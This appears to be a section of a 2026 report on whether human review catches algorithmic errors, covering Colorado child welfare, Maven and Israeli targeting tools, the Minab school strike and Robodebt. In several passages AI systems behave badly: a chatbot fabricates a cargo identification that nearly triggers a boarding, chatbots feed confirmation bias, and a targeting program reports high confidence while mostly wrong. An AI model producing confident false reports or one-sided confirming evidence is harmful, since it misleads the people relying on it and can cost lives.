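Grimon and Mills had to estimate the last comparison, because state law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone. They assumed that it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and that children whom only the workers would have investigated would be no worse off without a visit. This second assumption favours the algorithm, but the workers with the tool still did slightly better in the estimate. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

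People contribute most when they have relevant information that the tool lacks, and know that the tool lacks it. The Colorado workers had the new allegation, and the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' research used details from the case file. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants saw the same characteristics that the models used, so they had little new information to add when they overrode the advice. Under those conditions, a good algorithm may do better alone. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of bail decisions, an algorithm reduced either crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

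An agency can lose this advantage when it upgrades its software. The Colorado tool left out the new allegation partly because workers' text notes never reached the state's servers, and partly because the agency preferred to reserve some information for the workers. A system that also read the allegation might make better predictions, but the workers would have less to add, and the trial's results would no longer show whether their review was worth the time.

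## How targeting recommendations are reviewed in practice

Like the child-protection workers in Colorado, people who review military targets can improve on a tool's recommendations only if they see more than its output. They also need time to consider what they see. Evidence on whether they have this information and time comes from product demonstrations, testimony, leaks and a few investigations. Armed forces rarely publish logs that would show how long each reviewer took or how often reviewers rejected a recommendation.

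### From sensor data to a commander's approval

In the US system, a target goes through roughly six steps, though staff can repeat or reorder them.

| Step | What the software does | What a person can see and change |
|---|---|---|
| Merging data | Puts satellite, drone, radar and signals data on one display | An analyst can open the original image or report and check its date |
| Nominating | Marks possible targets and no-strike zones | An analyst can reject a mark or add something the software missed |
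| Ranking | Orders targets by strategic importance | Staff can reorder the list, but may never reach the bottom of it |
| Matching weapons | Proposes a weapon and munition for each target | Planners can pick another weapon or wait |
| Legal and civilian-harm checks | Drafts a legal justification for the strike | Lawyers and planners can object or ask for more intelligence |
| Approval | Presents the assembled strike package | The commander can approve it, refuse it or send it back |

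The middle column is based on Military Times and an article about Palantir's demonstrations, reposted by SoylentNews. The right-hand column lists what staff can do under normal procedure, but public accounts don't show how often they do it. Military Times reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the ranking and the legal drafting during the US war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

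A commander has the least chance of spotting an error made in the first step. Coordinates based on out-of-date intelligence look like any others by the time the commander sees them, as seems to have happened before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Analysts may also be checking less of this material before it goes out. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said in March that by June Maven would send military commands some intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", according to SoylentNews. Someone later in the process can still check that intelligence, but no analyst will have checked it before it is sent.

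Ranking nominations can create what War on the Rocks calls a "triage trap". If a commander has time to review only 50 of 1,000 nominations, the ranking effectively determines what happens to the other 950.

The legal draft carries a different risk, because it gives the lawyer the reasons that the lawyer is supposed to test. A draft that argues only for the strike doesn't help anyone find the case against it. Some of the reasons against a strike may not be in the data at all. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should, according to War on the Rocks. The article gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret talks about a ceasefire. A policy adviser may know about the talks when the targeting software has no data on them.

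Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the workforce of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times. Central Command runs US operations in the Middle East, so the one remaining team member covered the Iran war.

Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person using Maven took four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks shows little about how carefully the target was reviewed, since a team could spend two seconds or two days between clicks. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel that a commander "will ultimately be held responsible". But the commander still depends on what earlier reviewers had time to check.

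### Speed and accuracy figures

The best-known claim about Maven is that about 20 people using it in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues report this, citing a 2024 study by the defence researcher Emelia Probasco. The corps developed its methods largely in exercises, and the comparison covers how fast a cell can process targets but not how many of the nominations were wrong.

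A smaller targeting cell has fewer people to review recommendations. Whitworth said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people split them evenly, each would have to review 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. There is no public evidence that any unit works at that rate.

Strike totals from the Iran war don't show how long anyone had to review a target without the number of qualified reviewers, which the Pentagon does not appear to have published. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Military Times. War on the Rocks calculates this as roughly 86 seconds per decision, which assumes that one team made every decision in turn. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, each decision could have had 72 minutes, and planners may have vetted fixed sites such as air bases months before the war. Cameron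 Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported over 2,000 munitions used against 2,000 targets in 96 hours in a sworn statement quoted by The Debrief, which averages just under three minutes per target.

In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Pentagon has since added language models to Maven and has probably retrained its image recognition, so the gap may have narrowed or reversed. No newer public figure seems to measure the same task. SoylentNews mentions a January 2026 analysis by the think tank CSIS that put "error propagation" in AI-assisted targeting at 25% under variable conditions, but this is a different measure from the accuracy of object identification.

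Analysts looked at the nominations first, so even in 2024 the figures did not mean that 40% of strikes would hit the wrong target. It would be more useful to compare analysts working alone with analysts using Maven, but there is no such comparison like the one the Colorado researchers made.

Reviewers can't always tell from a confidence score which nominations to doubt. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test to Defense One, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

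Earlier strikes don't provide the missing information either. In February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. Central Command listed command centres and rocket launchers among the targets, while the Iraqi government said the strikes had also hit civilian sites. To learn whether Maven contributed to a disputed strike, an investigator would have to trace the strike back to the target's original nomination.

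### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed allegations of rubber-stamping concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military has used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and another called Lavender that deals with people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an investigation of Lavender based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

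The officers alleged that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and added nothing except their approval. The officers said that the army knew from a sample that around 10% of the identifications were wrong, and that it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant.

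If those numbers are right, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. An officer who checked only the target's sex could not have detected that the men among them were wrongly listed.

The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the relevant definitions.

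Gospel's role is less disputed, because the military described it on its own website in November 2023. The system produces a recommendation for a human researcher, and the military said the goal was for it to match the researcher's own identification completely. A match is a meaningful check only if the researcher makes that identification before seeing the recommendation. A former officer told +972 that the system had enabled a "mass assassination factory", which is an allegation about how the army used its output.

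Later reporting emphasizes the rules that commanders set more than earlier accounts did. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, write that the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, but they say this in a footnote without setting out the evidence. The New York Times reported the same month that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said its forces had followed the law.

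Both accounts can be true. When a commander lowers the confidence needed to list someone, more wrong names reach the reviewers. If the commander also raises the number of civilians a strike may kill, even a reviewer who spends an hour on a name may have to approve a strike that the old rules would have forbidden. Whoever set the two limits is then mostly responsible, much like a manager who sets a threshold for benefit fraud.

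Interviews like these can show that a practice existed somewhere, especially when several officers describe it separately and an official reply confirms part of it. They are poor evidence of how common it was, because officers who talk to reporters are not a random sample and each saw only part of the operation. The 20-second review could have been a habit at one desk for a month or standard practice across the army. The times recorded in the approval logs might show which, but outsiders cannot see them.

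### Vincennes and Patriot

Two older cases have stronger evidence, because official investigators could question the crews and examine recorded data. The crews made opposite mistakes.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation made the narrower finding that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a transponder code consistent with a civilian flight, while crew members reported that it was descending and linked it to a military code. The captain acted on the crew's reports, although the correct information was on the ship.

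On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile aimed at its radar. The crew, who had about a minute to respond, fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss looked beyond the crew's trust in the screen. It found that the Patriot system's criteria for classifying a missile were too broad, and that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats without preparing them to spot false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily compare what they saw with the wider air picture. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement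 and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

A quick way to check the system's classification against other information, such as the aircraft's altitude over the previous minute or a call to another unit, could have helped in both the Flight 655 and Patriot cases. Telling crews to trust the system more might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot errors more likely.

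### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, US forces got ready to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and an analyst had used a chatbot to prepare it, according to the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

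According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it, and stopped the operation.

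CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and only two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The story is credible because the sources agree on the main events, but the remark that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement of what a boarding would have led to.

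Human review stopped the operation, but the published accounts don't explain what prompted the second look. It might have been a routine check that works every time, or one sceptical officer. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts the case with the usual example of a human in the loop, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 doubted a computer warning of an American missile launch. Petrov knew that a machine had raised the alarm, but the commanders who received the ship report had no particular reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (The Maritime Executive) describes the report as formatted like any other.

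Rules for targeting software might not have helped. In The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in AI, pointed out that the chatbot was not designed for targeting. This general-purpose tool entered the process through a report, one of the routes that has no approval step of its own. Requiring analysts to mark AI-generated findings and link each one to its original document would be an easy precaution, and it would have let a reviewer open the manifest.

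CNN's sources also said no single standard exists for checking AI-generated intelligence. One said similar errors had happened before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the investigation. Some veteran intelligence officials blamed pressure on analysts to publish faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count of such errors.

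### Asking only for confirming evidence

AI can mislead an analyst without making anything up. Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser, gave the example of someone who suspects a house in a civilian area because a black pickup truck is parked nearby. The person asks an AI system for evidence that the house has a military use. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 apparently supporting clues, but the house can still be the wrong one.

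The Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-affiliated outlet, relayed this example in November 2026. The outlet has an interest in making American targeting look careless, and the scenario is hypothetical. But Moore is hardly hostile to the technology. He founded Lovelace AI, according to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor*.

Probability theory explains why the 15,000 clues may be worth so little. Evidence should change a belief according to how much more likely it is if the belief is true than if it is false:

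Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the house is military ÷ chance of it if the house is civilian)

Suppose the analyst starts with a 10% suspicion that a house is military, or odds of 1 to 9. A large enough search will find supporting clues near almost any house. Say it finds them every time for a military house and 99% of the time for a civilian one. Finding clues then multiplies the odds by 1/0.99, or about 1.01, which raises the suspicion from 10% to about 10.1%. An analyst who counted the clues as 15,000 separate confirmations would be nearly certain. Many of the clues may also repeat one original source.

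Current AI helps analysts find supporting evidence but does little to help them find contradictory evidence, according to MITRE's *Breaking Past AI’s Confirmation Bias*. The way chatbots converse may make this worse. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that Princeton researchers found a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as confirmatory evidence would, raising their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. A commander could require analysts to search for opposing evidence too, such as the best evidence that a family lives in a house recommended as a target. This would take a few more seconds of computing and some staff time to read the result.

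### The case that these tools improve judgment

Military officials argue that handing routine work to software gives people more time to think. Stanley (2026) told a House committee in May that the Maven team builds tools to "amplify human judgment", and that Central Command now takes hours instead of weeks to synchronise its targeting. Moore has argued that AI's speed should create more time for human judgment.

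At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, a tool built in Maven gives the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five staff hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. The figures come from one official, and nobody has independently verified them. If a targeting cell saved as much time each day and spent it on review, it could review 24 to 30 more targets for ten minutes each. But the software doesn't make a command spend the time that way, and the command could equally use it to process more targets.

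Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, argued in 2021 that AI could also save civilians by recognising targets better than people do. He cited an analysis that found misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties it examined from US operations in Afghanistan. If software halved deaths from misidentification and nothing else changed, total civilian deaths would fall by a quarter. But if it also led commanders to order twice as many strikes, deaths would be 50% higher than before.

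In an analysis for West Point's Lieber Institute, quoted by The Debrief, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett say that as many as 1,700 civilian deaths in the Iran war by May 2026 cast serious doubt on claims of unprecedented precision. The total does not show how many of those deaths followed an AI recommendation, or how many people would have died in a campaign of the same size without AI.

Extra time also helps little without trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven and helped bring AI into targeting, said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He still sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

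### The September 2026 hearing

Members of Congress have struggled to find out how this review works. The leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident a human was in the loop.

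On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn, a researcher on AI governance, said that an approval button does not prove effective control (Young Journalists Club). Approval can become a formality when systems produce output faster than an operator can assess it, particularly if the operator handles several systems at once.

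The witnesses' argument is consistent with the experiments on time pressure and on advice that people cannot check, but it was expert opinion and included no records from a targeting cell. The commission could do little to obtain such records because it has no power to advance legislation.

CNN published the story of the Chinese ship two days later. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that by 23 September Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A committee with access to classified material could start with the approval logs from the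 first day of the Iran war, to find out how many people reviewed the 1,000 targets, how many nominations they refused and what they looked at before approving the rest.

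## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The site had been a school for about a decade, but Central Command's staff had entered the site into Maven as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Maven then recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

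The fullest public account of the causes is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry described its findings anonymously and said they could share only part of them. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's report, so nobody outside the government can compare the officials' account with the records.

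### How many people died

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and staff at the school phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, according to the Associated Press (AP) reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The missiles arrived about an hour later. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the first missile hit the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

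| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 identified, possibly up to 168 | 123 identified |
| UN mission | At least 156 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian authorities, in March | At least 175 | No exact number |

AP reported the figures from Airwars and state media. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives the UN mission's count of children, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' total.

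Airwars has the most reliable count because its researchers identified victims by name. They found 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. They may have missed people whose names never became public, since Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out. According to AP, Iranian state media gave a total of 168 deaths, which matches the top of Airwars' range. Iran also used that number as a slogan, and its footballers wore it on pins when they arrived at the World Cup, which is a reason to treat it with care. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes a toll of 168 children plus 14 teachers to state media, but this is probably a mistake, given AP's report.

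### A base that had become a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the IRGC base as one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, The New Arab reported. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise-missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The base was next door to the school, but the UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base.

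At least one American analyst had noticed the change and logged remarks about it in 2019, in a digital tool that had no link to the main database for developing targets, where the site was still listed as an IRGC facility. The Decoder identifies that database as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditor flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Central Command officers then drew up the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to New York Times reporting cited by Human Rights Watch.

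Targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to another New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when the playground markings were already visible from above. Published accounts don't explain this discrepancy. The images may have been older than reported or too poor to show the markings, or the people who looked at them may not have recognised a school. Newer and sharper images would solve the first two problems, but an analyst who expects to see a base may overlook a playground even in a clear, recent image.

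### From the target list to the launch

After diplomatic talks collapsed, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

CNN reported in July that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, and CNN's three sources said that ignoring them contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab.

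Maven sped up the next step, in which staff prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one serves the operation's aims. This took hours in earlier conflicts, but before the attack on Iran, staff did much of it in several minutes. They could have used the time saved to check the intelligence, but no public account suggests that they did. In March, Defense One concluded that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate its steps.

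Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials from the inquiry, though it isn't clear why. Their mistake was an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure.

This expectation is hard to reconcile with CNN's report. If the targeting platform was already warning people about old data, they had little reason to wait for Maven to do it. The warnings may have reached only the people who developed targets in advance, and not those who trusted Maven later in the process. Whether staff saw the warnings affects who should be held responsible. An officer who dismissed a warning can be asked to justify that choice, but if staff misunderstood what the software does, whoever trained them may be at fault.

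The military also has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official said skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

Pentagon investigators found that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at every stage of review, The New Indian Express reported. A long chain of reviewers protects civilians much less when they all start from the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of catching a wrong classification. If they check it independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if they all rely on one database entry and are right or wrong together, they will miss it 50% of the time, as a single reviewer would.

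### Cuts to the civilian-harm teams

No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Biden administration had built up the teams' work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth's cuts reduced several of the teams to fewer than 20 people altogether and left one person on Central Command's team. Staffing was only part of the reason the teams did not review the site. The officials also described a decision not to involve them in planning and operations. Their review had become routine but was never mandatory.

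The cuts also stopped work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, according to Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Bryant told AP that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date.

The officials could not say whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site. Reviewers map a site's civilian surroundings and assess who is likely to be there, so they would have had a good chance of finding a school with its own website. But one person could not have reviewed the whole list. At ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or almost a week of nonstop work. The former team of ten could have finished in about 17 hours.

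### Human error, over-reliance and bad data

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs. The compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance, probably from a list compiled over decades. AI mostly helps the military identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

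The officials who spoke to Bloomberg had worked on the inquiry and gave their account six months later, so they had probably seen more of the evidence. They listed over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with outdated intelligence, compressed planning and the cuts to civilian-harm staff.

Albergotti's sources are right that the error began with people, who created the record and failed to correct it. That doesn't rule out over-reliance, which is also a human error. It also doesn't mean that more AI would have prevented the strike. According to Albergotti, software could compare old and new images of a site, but reviewers normally sent it only targets where they had already noticed something odd. Someone who trusted the record had no reason to ask for the comparison.

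Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. But they said users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. This resembles the gap Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described, in which makers and users each leave a duty to the other. Palantir also employs former senior officers, some of them in Central Command's headquarters, to keep the software running. They were well placed to hear what staff expected of it, though no one has reported that they did.

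US forces made similar errors before they had these tools. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with earlier strikes, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in 2015, two years before the Pentagon launched Project Maven. AI's larger effect is to let a force act on more old records at once. If 1% of the entries behind a 1,000-target list were as outdated as Minab's, planners with only days to check the list would have to find ten wrong targets.

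### What Claude did

Reports disagree about how the US military used Anthropic's Claude in the campaign, and none connects the model specifically to the Minab record. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times wrote that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents for Maven. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but that the model did not draw up target lists.

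The last of these sources has an interest in distancing Claude from the strike. The Decoder's figure is also doubtful. It is close to the number of targets US forces hit that day, so someone may have confused targets struck with targets suggested. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined in March to comment on whether AI had a role in the school strike, citing the investigation.

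If Claude ranked the site or summarised its file, it presumably worked from a record that listed the school as an IRGC facility. It could have detected the contradiction only if it had the 2019 note, recent images or public information about the school, and there is no report that it had any of these. Maven's logs, if they are complete, should show whether Claude processed the Minab file and what it produced.

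### Changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target, checking for facts that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the re-review had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes in all, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of later Bloomberg reporting. The military also added more public information about civilian activity around targets and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

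Maven now does roughly what some staff had wrongly assumed it did in February. The Pentagon could test the new function by running it on the target list from the first day of the war. To pass, the function would need to flag the school and raise few enough false alarms that staff had time to investigate each one. There is no public record of such a test.

The change could also encourage reviewers to treat a target without a flag as checked, the habit that contributed to the strike, since they now have a better reason to do so. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person still has to fix each entry it flags. Otherwise, the same mistake may appear on the next target list.

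### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, the officials from the inquiry said. By early March a preliminary review had found that US forces were probably responsible, and the full investigation began that month. By September it had been nearly complete for several months. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, The Yeshiva World reported. President Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us."

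The Pentagon has been quicker in other cases. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The Army also investigated an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike. It briefed at least three of the families in mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Army has not published that report either, but it told those families its conclusions. Relatives complained of a lack of accountability.

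More than two dozen senators, led by Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote in July asking for the Minab findings within a week and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. It gave the same answer in October, when anonymous sources said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth that month about civilian casualties in Iran. Some Republicans also want more information. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough.

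The elections have passed. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report or announced disciplinary action over the strike.

Congress may use the annual defence bill to force the Pentagon to share its report on Minab. The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so it could avoid the deadline by continuing to call the investigation ongoing. The provision also does not guarantee that the public will see the report. The Senate's draft seeks to compel the release of the Minab report and other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a final text in mid-October.

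### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks when it struck Minab and a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day. The finding is not legally binding, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires. The mission had no access to Iran. It interviewed 73 witnesses for a report that also covers the Iranian government's repression of protesters, its chair said in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026).

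The mission claimed that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The evidence for this is strong, because the planners chose when the war would start and the signs of a school had been visible for years. The mission also claimed that US forces attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The second claim matters because, as Human Rights Watch explains, recklessness can make a violation a war crime, while ordinary carelessness cannot.

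The public evidence conflicts on whether those involved were aware of the risk. If the reviewers were as confident in the classification as Pentagon investigators reportedly found, they may not have recognised it. But if CNN's sources are right, officials chose to ignore warnings about old data, and at least some of them knew that records on the list could be wrong. A prosecutor would still have to show what those officials knew about this site, which would probably require the alert logs and approval records.

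Some legal commentators found the mission's reasoning weak. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) appeared on Opinio Juris two days after the report, and Rona argued in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

The US government rejected the finding. A White House spokeswoman said that the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In Gulf News's account, neither response addressed how US forces had verified the target.

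The mission also called for full compensation for the victims. Compensation is the state's responsibility, so the United States could pay the families in Minab before it decides which analysts, commanders or contractors were to blame.

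## Cases from welfare, immigration and health administration

The Pentagon has not released its Minab inquiry, but courts and commissions have published long reports on failures in welfare administration. Their investigators could read internal legal advice and question officials under oath, so these reports provide much better evidence of who knew about an error than anything public on military targeting.

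Simple software caused some of the worst harm. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS applied rules that people had written. The US immigration detention tool and Avola, a benefits tool in a Dutch city, also work this way, and the UK Home Office describes its IPIC tool as rules-based. The model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, however, used machine learning, and the companies in Medicare's WISeR trial use various kinds of AI.

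### How Robodebt created false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The system took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across the fortnights. It then compared this average with what the person had declared for each fortnight. By law, benefits depended on actual fortnightly income, so the method was reliable only for people with steady pay.

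Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights the worker truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit starts to fall, and then lose 50 cents of it for each extra dollar.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
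|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The false overpayment comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The scheme usually added a 10% penalty, so someone who owed nothing would be asked to pay A$6,435.

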